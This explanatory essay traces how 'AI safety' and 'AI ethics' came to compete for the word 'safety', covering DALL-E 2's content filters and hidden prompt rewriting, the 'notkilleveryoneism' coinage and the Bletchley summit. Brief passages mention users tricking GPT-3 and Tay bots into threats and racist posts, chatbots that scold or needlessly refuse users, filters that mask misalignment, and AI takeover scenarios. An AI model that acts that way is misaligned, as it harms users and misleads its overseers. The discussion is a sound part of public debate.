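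Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety's share grew from 0.5% in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (roughly 1,300), overtaking the share for ethics. This helps explain why ethicists feel crowded out, but safety can grow without taking anything from ethics. Häggström cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was in the headlines. Grunewald could not establish what caused the gain.

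The topics of AI ethics and AI safety research may be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the wording of papers in the two fields has grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They caution that researchers' use of AI writing tools may explain some of the recent similarity.

People who train reinforcement-learning agents and people who study welfare offices would seldom write papers together even if they got on well, so the small number of joint papers is not a measure of contempt.

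### *Gender Shades*

Gebru was already well known for *Gender Shades* (2018), which she wrote with Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They tested commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they built a new one from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by skin tone, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in 2017. The error rates were:

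| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A test by skin colour alone or sex alone would have understated the problem. Face++, for example, did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions, and when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

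These numbers describe software from 2017 and are now out of date. They also cover only guesses of a person's sex from clear, front-facing portraits, so they don't show how often the police would arrest the wrong person. But anyone with the photos and access to the software could check the numbers, whatever their politics, and the numbers have nothing to do with what people are allowed to say.

### What ethics researchers study

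*Gender Shades* examines how accurately and fairly a system treats different groups, a concern fairly typical of the field. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues read the 224 papers that FAccT, the main fairness conference, published from 2018 to 2021. They assigned 69% to fairness, 26% to transparency, 26% to accountability and 17% to long-term social impact, with many papers counted under more than one heading. Long-term impact covered disinformation and political polarisation, the topics closest to speech, along with several others.

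The datasets these researchers used also suggest what concerned them. Of 75 papers that relied on a ready-made dataset, 14 used census records for predicting people's income, 13 used COMPAS (which contains scores American courts use to predict reoffending), and 8 used records of German loan applicants.

Lenders and Oloo come closest to counting fairness papers by area of life. They sorted 1,570 papers on algorithmic fairness, from FAccT and elsewhere, by the setting each dealt with. Health, criminal justice, the courts and employment were the most common. Twelve papers dealt with policing and 8 with social media, which made social media about 0.5% of the total. Even in 2023, though, only 28% of papers focused on a particular setting, because most researchers worked on general methods. The 0.5% also underestimates the share of work on speech. Lenders and Oloo searched for terms such as "fair"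 and "discrimination", which would miss many papers on content moderation, and they could file a paper on hate speech under language technology without giving it a setting.

The largest category in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection of ethics papers combines discrimination and toxic language. The four most common topics within it were biased automated decisions, a lack of good ways to measure fairness, bias in what models learn and bias in how people produce data. The collection also includes papers on labour, which cover software that manages employees and the mistreatment of the low-paid workers who label training data. Calculating the exact percentage of papers about speech would require sorting them again. On the existing counts, speech is the subject of a minority of the papers, far fewer than address decisions about people's health, liberty and work.

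Race is a smaller part of AI ethics research than critics might expect. Silva identified 254 papers that focused on race. About 140 of them (55%) appeared at three ethics conferences, where they made up roughly 8% of the papers published. Only 3 of the 254 described racial harm in terms of safety, so these researchers had hardly appropriated the term in their papers.

### Left-leaning researchers and political findings

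Aaronson was probably right about how ethicists vote. Laufer and colleagues surveyed people involved with FAccT, and of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The rest wrote in their own answers, most often "socialist". Only 60 of the 918 people who received the survey replied, so the true mix may be different, but conservatives seem unlikely to be a large group. The five researchers who ran the survey also all placed themselves on the left, and said they would like the conference to be more politically diverse.

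Some respondents thought politics affected the work. One complained of colleagues "viewing research with a specific ideological prism rather than a scientific prism". Another reported "true disdain towards engineers". These complaints came from within the field, which suggests that outsiders who called AI ethics political hadn't invented the problem.

Other insiders wanted the field to be more political. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined papers from FAccT and its sister conference AIES. They judged that most of the papers named no specific harm to marginalised groups or only hinted at one, and they considered this a serious failing. A critic who claimed that the field was full of activism would have to account for this finding.

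Politics can affect which questions researchers ask without making their findings false. A field with almost no conservatives may be slow to check whether a system treats religious or conservative users unfairly. Such gaps also have other causes. Lenders and Oloo found only eight papers in fifteen years on discrimination against disabled people, a group that left-wing researchers have good reason to care about.

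Politics also affects what people want done about a result. Someone who accepts the error rates in *Gender Shades* might ask companies to improve their software, or want to stop the police from using facial recognition no matter how accurate it becomes. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft halted or ruled out sales to American police. People can oppose these political decisions and still accept the error rates.

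## DALL-E 2's content filters and the damage feared for AI safety's reputation

In April 2022, OpenAI gave a small group of users access to DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from text. By September, more than 1.5 million people were using it to make over two million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Many people who had never followed the quarrel between ethicists and alignment researchers therefore came across an AI company's content rules, which OpenAI told them were for safety.

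### What OpenAI called safety

On 20 July, OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list to use DALL-E 2. The "Safety" section of its announcement, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), lists four kinds of measure. To make deception harder, OpenAI rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and requests for pictures of public figures. It blocked violent, adult and political content. It had changed the system to draw a wider variety of people, and it used software and human reviewers to watch for misuse. Most of this is ordinary trust and safety work, and none of it deals with losing control of an AI. Because OpenAI chose the heading itself, the list is weak evidence that ethics researchers took over the word "safety".

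OpenAI's rules on faces in DALL-E 2 kept changing. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company had asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures of faces while it worked on the model's biases. When the company relaxed its rules in June, The Decoder (2022) reported that OpenAI had been worried about fake pictures of celebrities and politicians. OpenAI had both an AI ethics reason and a trust and safety reason for restricting faces. In September, it allowed users to edit photos of real faces. PetaPixel reported in *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) that the company credited "improvements in our safety system" and mentioned a surgeon who had used DALL-E to show patients how they might look after reconstruction.

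Few users seem to have broken the rules. Users had made three million images by May. Jang reported that software or users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. Even if people had downloaded or shared every image, that would be fewer than 450 confirmed violations. The figure leaves out requests that the filters had already blocked, so it doesn't show how many people tried to break the rules.

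### A filter that removed women

OpenAI also removed sexual and violent images from the training data. According to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, engineers trained classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, on a few hundred examples and then had people label the difficult cases. They set the classifiers to discard anything doubtful. This removed about 5% of the data, and most of the discarded images broke no rule.

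To test the filters, the engineers trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on all the images and one on only those that passed the filters. Given the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on all the images drew more men than women, and the copy trained on the filtered images drew almost only men. The filters had cut appearances of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering might be biased too.

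The engineers corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight. Another classifier estimated the probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one. Each image counted *p*/(1 − *p*) times in training, so an image with *p* = 0.8 counted four times. Afterwards, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values.

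The correction removed only the imbalance that the filters had added, and the original images still favoured men. According to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, the preview version of DALL-E 2 drew only white-looking men in suits when asked for a CEO. Filters continued to remove too many images of women after DALL-E 2, and OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists this as one reason the company loosened its broad filters.

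### Prompt rewriting and the sign test

On 18 July, two days before the wider launch, OpenAI announced that DALL-E would now draw people who "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". In OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company explained only that the technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender. A spokesperson later gave more detail for New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). The technique was prompt rewriting, which works roughly like this:

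1. A user types a request, such as "a portrait of a CEO".
2. Software checks whether the request describes a person without specifying race or gender.
3. If so, the software may add words such as "black" or "female", using weights based on the world's population.
4. The image model receives the longer request and draws a picture. The user sees the picture but not the added words.

Users discovered the added words almost immediately. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that on the day of the announcement, Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". DALL-E 2 produced images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The software had apparently added these words to the end of the prompt, so they became the sign's text. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says" and got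 a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that readable words rarely appeared in generated images unless they were in the prompt.

Suppose the model draws women in 10% of its CEO pictures, and the software adds "woman" to half the prompts. If the model always draws a woman when the word is there, the new share is

(0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 55%.

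More generally, if the software adds "woman" to a fraction *a* of prompts and the model draws women at a rate *p* for the rest, the share of women is *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*. To get an even split in this example, the software would have to add the word to about 44% of prompts. The model hasn't changed and still draws women only 10% of the time without the added word.

The company can therefore set the proportion almost directly, but it has to choose a target, which might be based on the world's population, the proportion of real CEOs who are women, or something else. This is a political choice in the broad sense, though leaving the training data alone would also favour one answer. Prompt rewriting can produce absurd results when the subject already implies a person's race, as it did in Google's Gemini in 2024.

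OpenAI reported that users in an internal test were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't publish the starting figure, which can't have been more than about 8%, since 12 times any larger share would exceed 100%. The share afterwards could have been 12% or 90%.

Ethics researchers were among the critics of the change. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that it was "a sticking plaster" that made the model seem less biased without changing the society behind the data. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". They considered it mainly self-serving because it coincided with the commercial launch.

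Offert and Phan were openly political, arguing that the problem with such models is whiteness rather than bias. Someone who regards AI ethics as left-wing could fairly cite their paper as evidence. But they did not want OpenAI to add hidden words to people's prompts, and the company's critics on the left and right could agree in opposing that. Even so, complaints about pictures of white men had given OpenAI a reason to act.

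### Stable Diffusion without OpenAI's rules

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released a rival image generator, Stable Diffusion. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers, so it could change the rules for everyone at once. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion's code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) notes that it ran on most recent consumer hardware.

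Stable Diffusion's licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The model came with a filter for unwanted images, which Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* calls a "Safety Classifier", but users could adjust the filter or, as ActuIA reported, turn it off. The model also lacked DALL-E 2's block on public figures, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Someone had leaked the model before its official release, and people on the forum 4chan had used it to make nude images.

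### Yitz's three arguments

In September 2022, a LessWrong user called Yitz, who had some background in public relations, described filters like OpenAI's as "safety theater". Yitz suspected that companies mainly wanted to protect themselves from liability. Yitz argued that a company that really thought a capability was dangerous should not release the model, because other developers would copy it within months and leave out the filters. Stable Diffusion had come out about four months after DALL-E 2.

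Yitz first argued that censorship is usually wrong and that later generations tend to disagree with the censors. Yitz's main example was the Hays Code, Hollywood's old morality rules, which had also hindered anti-Nazi films. Yitz also mentioned a Chinese image generator that rejected prompts containing "democracy", and expected rules against sexual content to most affect subjects such as queer life, feminism and war.

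Yitz also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader objected that a general case against censorship doesn't explain why a company should let its model produce slurs or threats. People had already tricked a bot built on GPT-3 into making violent threats. Yitz answered that software can't measure violence or offensiveness directly, so it relies on crude signs. On TikTok, for example, people avoid the filters by replacing sensitive words with similar-sounding ones, which makes sex education videos harder to find. The reader thought such mistakes mattered much less when filtering a machine's output than when filtering a person's speech. Yitz agreed that the argument was not especially strong here.

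Yitz's second argument was that filters hide misalignment. When a filter catches a model's harmful output, the model still has the fault, but people may think it safer than it is. Developers may also miss serious bugs because nobody sees the worst outputs. In the CEO example, users see women in 55% of the pictures and can't tell that the model would draw them in only 10%.

One LessWrong reader replied that safety researchers already assume output filters won't prevent extinction. A reader on the other forum added that if simple filters can restrain a model, it is unlikely to be the most worrying kind. For these reasons, researchers might not be fooled, but customers and company managers still could be.

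The third argument was about reputation. Yitz warned that if companies present content filters as AI safety, people who dislike the filters will dismiss the whole field, including work on extinction risk. Open-source developers who might have helped could become opponents. Yitz partly blamed safety advocates, because many people saw OpenAI as the leading AI safety organisation, and OpenAI had become known for holding back its language model GPT-2 and restricting faces in DALL-E.

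Yitz wanted companies to block as few requests as possible, to admit when they blocked one for legal reasons, and to use different terms for reducing bias and preventing extinction. Where companies had to limit a model, Yitz preferred removing material from the training data, because users would find that less oppressive than a refusal. But in the GLIDE experiment, filtering the data had made the model more biased in a way that outsiders could not easily trace. A LessWrong reader objected on moral grounds to Yitz's advice about training data, calling it a way to get censorship past people without their noticing, and wanted companies to make censorship obvious so that people could trust them.

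### Objections and a partisan version of the warning

Another LessWrong reader pointed out that online platforms already used "safety" for dealing with material such as pornography and racism. On this view, the two meanings overlapped largely by accident, and people worried about extinction should find another word, and several later proposed one. This explains OpenAI's choice of heading well, but the confusion could still harm AI safety's reputation even if it was accidental.

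Some readers thought filtering might teach researchers something about alignment, because getting a model to avoid certain pictures is a small case of getting it to do what its developers intend. One recalled a manager on OpenAI's safety team making the same argument. Another replied that researchers could study this without imposing restrictions on customers. One reader defended moderation by saying that it improved the social media sites they visited every day, and expected automated filters to become more useful as AI produced more of what people see online.

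The same reader doubted that the confusion mattered. They asked which influential people disliked content filters, sympathised with work on extinction risk, and understood both kinds of safety but still mixed them up. Few people fit that description, but Yitz worried about those who understood neither field. Yitz argued that politicians and business leaders follow public opinion and would avoid the field if Silicon Valley came to see AI ethicists as "partisan, paternalistic censors".

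On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader put the warning in more partisan terms, writing that tens of millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians, perhaps more, saw censorship by technology companies as biased towards the left. The reader said these people might think that AI safety meant automating that censorship and building "woke values" into AI. Someone replied that the left was just as frustrated by censorship of sex education and queer topics. The first reader accepted this and admitted dramatising one side's view.

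A LessWrong reader offered a commercial explanation. Internet trolls had got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist tweets, and companies such as Google feared that newspapers would attack their models for anything similar. Brand safety explains DALL-E 2's rules better than left-wing politics does, because a company worried about its reputation has reason to block nudity, gore and fake pictures of politicians as well as racist stereotypes.

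### The missing evidence

Yitz's evidence that filters were hurting AI safety's reputation was a handful of tweets, chosen more or less at random from searches for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". One reader noted that none had reached 1,000 likes, and another said they could find two opposing tweets for each one. The tweets showed that some people mocked AI safety because of content filters, but not how common this was or whether those people had previously thought better of the field.

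Later studies have examined parts of the question. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to test whether trust in AI companies, the government and the technology predicted support for slowing AI development. It did not test the effect of content refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants read answers from four chatbots, some of which refused their requests. Whether a chatbot complied had a moderate effect on how helpful and satisfying people found it. Participants also gave their opinions of chatbot safeguards in general, but those opinions are different from trust in research on extinction risk.

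No survey or experiment appears to have tested whether content refusals reduce trust in AI safety as a field. Researchers could test this by showing people the same refusal, explained as "safety" to some and "company policy" to others, and then asking everyone about funding work to prevent an AI catastrophe. OpenAI still calls its image filters a "safety stack" in *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, from April 2026.

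## The dispute over the word "safety" and the coinage "AI notkilleveryoneism"

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have changed the name of their work several times since 2000. Only the latest change came from annoyance at content filters. Earlier ones came from disagreements within the field, and one may have been meant to make the subject more respectable by making it sound broader.

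### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build an advanced AI that would be good for humanity. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reports that he called such a system a Friendly AI, meaning one whose actions benefit people on the whole. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later stopped trying to speed up advanced AI and worked on its dangers instead. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes this as a move from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

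The old name still has supporters. One LessWrong user compares people facing a superintelligence to ants facing a human. The user argues that some humans are friendly to ants, but the difference in power is too great for any human to be really "safe" for them.

The term "AI safety" caught on around 2015. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who later became a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, sees its adoption as an effort to make the fear of extinction respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. The paper covers accidents, often using a cleaning robot as the example, and mentions fairness and privacy as separate issues.

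Krueger recalls that people also used to divide the subject into "short-term safety" and "long-term safety". They put AI ethics in the short-term half, along with self-driving cars, although the people working on the two had almost nothing to do with each other. He thinks the broad name partly won acceptance but also had a downside. At the UK institute, his fellow research director Yarin Gal described his own field as AI safety rather than "AI existential safety". Krueger says people had popularised the longer term to stop the shorter one from losing its meaning.

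If Krueger is right, people worried about extinction broadened the term "AI safety" themselves years before ChatGPT. His account is one participant's memory, and others may have chosen the name for simpler reasons. But it weakens the complaint that AI ethics took over a word with a settled, narrow meaning.

### The several meanings of "alignment"

By 2021, when Krueger wrote his doctoral thesis, "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the name for technical work against extinction. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, says he first met the word in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase "value alignment", which meant matching a machine's goals to human values, and that MIRI then used "aligned" for a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Christiano wrote about "AI control" until 2017, when MIRI suggested "AI alignment" to him. He uses the term for the problem of building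 systems that try to do what their operators want.

None of these definitions covers only extinction. Christiano thinks the community defined its terms badly from the start, and he therefore rejects the story that another community corrupted a clear word. Yudkowsky had used "alignment" for all the research needed to make advanced AI turn out well, which Christiano calls an "absolutely terrible definition" because almost anything might count. The person he was answering conceded that the word had never referred only to extinction, but maintained that it had usually been about extinction on LessWrong.

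By Christiano's definition, a chatbot that refuses to tell a rude joke is aligned if its operator wants it to refuse. A company could therefore describe its content rules as alignment without misusing the word. But in December 2022 Christiano warned that if companies used alignment to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", people frustrated by those systems might turn against alignment itself. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, agreed with the warning but objected to the idea that work on extinction risk is separate from work on present-day AI.

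### Soares's objection to "safety"

On 7 October 2022, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, posted *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* under the name So8res, explaining why he avoided the word "safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

Soares thought "safety" named only part of the goal. He wanted AI to produce an excellent long-term future, and a useless machine can be perfectly safe. Researchers who aimed only for safety might build a harmless system that did nothing to stop someone else from building a dangerous one. He also thought the word attracted people who oppose taking any risk, even when the benefits are much larger.

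By his own standard, an AGI would be safe if using it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He expected current methods to do much worse, and he argued that anyone who could get the risk of a useful AGI down to 50% could probably reduce it much further. A reader called nullaogara disagreed with his whole approach, arguing that safety is a continuing process that includes monitoring and careful deployment, not a property of one machine.

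Soares's objections to "safety" have nothing to do with bias research, left-wing politics, speech or ethicists' use of the word. He preferred "alignment", but wrote that it was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need a replacement.

### The new word and its spread

The phrase behind "AI notkilleveryoneism" appears in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which still uses the word "alignment". In it, he asks only for good reason to believe that a powerful AI "will not kill literally everyone".

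On 21 March 2023, MIRI (2023) published a post by Soares on its website about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". This is an early use with a firm date, though probably not the first. Soares added "alignment" in brackets but didn't explain the joke, so he seems to have expected some readers to know it. Christiano was sympathetic to what he called the "recent amusing proposal", though he usually described the goal in a longer phrase. On 29 March, Yudkowsky expressed the same idea without the coinage in his Time magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, where he specified safety "in the sense of 'not killing literally everyone'".

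The word soon spread beyond MIRI. Worley (2023) titled a 10 May blog post *AI Notkilleveryoneism*. He was pleased that people could now discuss the danger openly, after an open letter had called for a pause in AI development and Yudkowsky had replied that a pause wasn't enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also adopted the word, and by February 2024 he was referring to the risk of extinction as "what we used to call AI safety". An account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes spread the word through jokes. A forum user called plex shared a large collection of memes, most of them from that account, on the website AI Safety Info.

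During the Gemini controversy in February 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never really endorsed the term "AI safety", and that "AI alignment" was the name worth saving. But he would use "AI notkilleveryoneism" where possible, because "alignment" had also come to mean "systems that scold users". The chatbots he was complaining about were built by companies, not ethics researchers.

On another occasion he did make the complaint political, saying that "AI safety" now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". Some readers on LessWrong, the rationalists' own forum, hadn't noticed the change in meaning. One thought he was simply wrong, since people usually call those topics AI ethics. When someone in the same discussion claimed that "AI safety" now belonged to a different group with a different political programme, another user replied,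 "Wait, who?"

### Objections to "notkilleveryoneism"

"Notkilleveryoneism" is an awkward word to use in a grant application or before a parliamentary committee. One LessWrong user liked the idea of renaming the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, along these lines, but said they had no short phrase that was "actually reasonable to say".

"AI existential safety" is more suitable for formal use than "AI notkilleveryoneism". One researcher who preferred it noted that both terms are 21 characters long, including spaces, and decided to add "existential" to "AI safety research" on a résumé. Burden and colleagues use the term in their academic history and define it as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral importance. These risks can include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

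The word "notkilleveryoneism" leaves out AI takeovers that some people survive, which some safety researchers think are more likely than extinction. A LessWrong user who took the risk of a takeover seriously put the chance that it would kill everyone at less than 50%, reasoning that an AI might care very slightly about people or have bargaining reasons not to kill them all. The user thought a billion or more deaths were a real possibility, but still found the new word misleading. They compared it to describing efforts to limit Vladimir Putin's power as preventing him from killing everyone in the United States. Few people expect him to do that, and there are better reasons to limit his power.

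The user was replying to a writer who said he didn't use the word but agreed that he should check whether he was mixing up extinction and takeover. Worley thought that even extinction might not be the worst outcome, and said it still felt weird to talk about stakes higher than killing all humans.

Another critic complained that Yudkowsky had told people to drop "AI safety" and offered a replacement that hardly anyone used, which left a well-funded political movement without a name its members would accept. The critic decided to call them "doomers", knowing that they considered it rude, because they also objected to "AI safety" as inaccurate.

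Outsiders still use both "AI safety" and "doomer". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote of "the AI safety movement's most influential donors" and reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. "AI safety" is also still normal among people close to Yudkowsky. In July 2026, MIRI helped pay for a month-long residency for influencers. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reported that Yudkowsky visited, along with "AI safety experts".

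### London and Bletchley, November 2023

Governments were adopting the term "AI safety" while safety advocates were looking for a replacement. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit focused on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the UK government announced an AI Safety Institute to test them.

In a speech in London the same week, US Vice President Kamala Harris accepted that AI could threaten humanity as a whole but wanted "safety" to cover harm to individuals too. If an old man lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, wasn't that existential for him? Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, later said the American definition of safety included young people's mental health, fraud against older consumers and algorithmic surveillance of workers.

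The two governments differed less than their speeches suggested. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) quote the British documents. The summit's discussion paper divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and the societal harms included bias, fairness and disruption to jobs. The UK institute's description of its work mentioned "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination. The UK had narrowed the range of systems it would examine much more than the range of harms.

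British critics disagreed about how broadly to define safety. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, had asked for a definition that covered discriminatory hiring software and poor conditions for workers who help to build AI. John Tasioulas, the director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the summit's final declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the UN's development goals. Many safety advocates shared this ethicist's complaint, which suggests that the broader definition was not a project of AI ethics as a whole.

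The United States created its own AI Safety Institute, whose responsibilities ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills. Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

### Yudkowsky and Nelson in Semafor

On 8 March 2024, two weeks after Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, the news site Semafor published *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024). It reported that a White House advisory committee had just discussed what the term should include. One attendee feared that combining content moderation with protection against bioweapons would make AI safety look like "woke AI" to conservatives.

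Yudkowsky told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly were different projects and needed different names. He said that most people who work on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were trying to broaden every word for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, also thought the confusion was deliberate but proposed a different motive. He said it benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion), who were good at getting their way in bureaucracies. They would gain from the prestige of "safety" whether or not work on extinction risk suffered.

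Nelson answered that the broad meaning had come first. She said that academic researchers had worked out what safe algorithms required, and that trust and safety teams at technology companies had built on their work. In her view, the UK had tried to narrow an established field to technical questions about future systems, while the United States had kept the original meaning.

Yudkowsky was right that many ethicists dismissed the risk of extinction, and Häggström's collection of examples supports him. The best evidence for the rest of his guess is *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, which Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar published in Science in July 2023. They argued that unchecked technology threatens human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe means dealing with risks to "those values, too". They were certainly trying to influence what "safety" would mean, but they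 did so openly, and the word "too" suggests that they wanted to add to existing concerns rather than replace them.

Yudkowsky's explanation also fits badly with what ethicists wrote for each other. The papers on race that Silva counted almost never described racial harm as a safety issue, though one would expect ethicists to use the word "safety" often in their papers if they had planned to take it over.

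Nelson was right about technology companies, which had had trust and safety teams since the late 1990s, but her claim is weaker for the phrase "AI safety". Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade the phrase had belonged to a small group worried about catastrophe, while people studying bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in other fields. The names of Google's teams support him. Gebru and Mitchell led a team called Ethical AI. Another ethics group was called Responsible Innovation, and most of its employees came under the heading of safety when Google reorganised it. A company spokesman told Wired that 90% of the group moved into Trust and Safety.

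Albergotti sided with those who wanted a narrow meaning. He compared AI safety to the US agency for workplace safety, which protects people from injury but doesn't handle discrimination or retrain workers who lose their jobs. This is a good argument for giving different problems to different offices, but a weaker one for restricting the word "safety", since people talk about food safety and road safety without confusing them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, also favored naming the specific problem. He said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

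### Safety engineering and "concept creep"

Engineers used the word "safety" long before either side did. Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, start from the definition used in safety science, the discipline behind the standards for cars, aircraft and nuclear plants. Under this definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant death, injury or severe psychological damage. One of their sources for the definition dates from 1976.

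They argue that "safety" has since undergone what the psychologist Nick Haslam calls concept creep. Haslam's examples include "bullying", which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a stronger child towards a weaker one. The word spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as adults excluding a colleague at work, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act between equals.

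According to Fearnley and Habli, the same has happened to "safety" in AI:

- **Horizontally**, it now covers systemic injustice, such as biased decisions about loans. It also covers existential risk from systems that don't exist yet.
- **Vertically**, it now covers milder harm to people's emotions, such as anxiety from using social media or dependence on a chatbot.

In the study, which appeared at the AI ethics conference AIES, Fearnley and Habli put the concerns of Yudkowsky and Nelson in the same category. They describe both as newcomers who stretched an engineering term, but don't say whether this was good or bad. They think a broad definition helps people notice how different risks interact and makes companies specify which harms they have dealt with. But it also causes quarrels within the field and could leave "safety" with no practical meaning.

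The vertical change helps explain how rules about offensive text came under "safety". Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who wanted safety tests for chatbots to include insults, hate speech and sexual content because of their effect on mental wellbeing. Someone concerned about teenagers could support such tests without holding left-wing views on race or sex.

Extinction is a doubtful example of concept creep, however. Killing everyone clearly harms human health, and an engineer using the 1976 definition would surely call a machine that did it unsafe. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the ability to create value and meaning. Only that part goes beyond the old definition, so "notkilleveryoneism", though a silly word, names the part of existential risk that safety engineers would recognise most easily. Some bias work fits the old definition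 too. For example, software that overlooks heart disease in women harms their health, whereas software that unfairly refuses them a loan usually doesn't.

The study can't show which newer use of "safety" came first. Fearnley and Habli collected examples but didn't count how often people used the word in each sense from year to year. Most of the statements about AI that they quote date from 2023 or later, when both uses were already common. They also had to choose a starting point, and chose their own discipline's definition. Someone who started from trust and safety in the 1990s would count harassment as part of the original meaning and extinction as a later addition.

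### Deliberate capture or a shared word

Which group came first depends on whether the term is "safety" or "AI safety". Engineers were the first to use "safety", and online companies had applied it to abuse and fraud before MIRI existed. People worried about catastrophe were probably the first sizeable group to call their field "AI safety". When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in 2022, its staff could have taken the word "safety" from online companies or from the AI safety field.

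Neither Yudkowsky nor Solana offered evidence that ethicists captured the word "safety" on purpose, such as a message in which bias researchers discussed using it to push out work on extinction. Mowshowitz, who shared much of Yudkowsky's frustration, thought the confusion had "very corporate, standard, default reasons". He did accuse accelerationists of spreading it in bad faith, saying they were trying to make AI safety and AI ethics look like the same thing.

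People still had reasons to compete for the word. As Fearnley and Habli point out, the definition of safety affects who gets funding, which experts governments consult and what regulators look at. After Bletchley, some governments had institutes with "AI Safety" in their names, and researchers on bias had an obvious interest in joining their work. Krueger says people worried about extinction had chosen the word in about 2015 because they wanted to be taken seriously.

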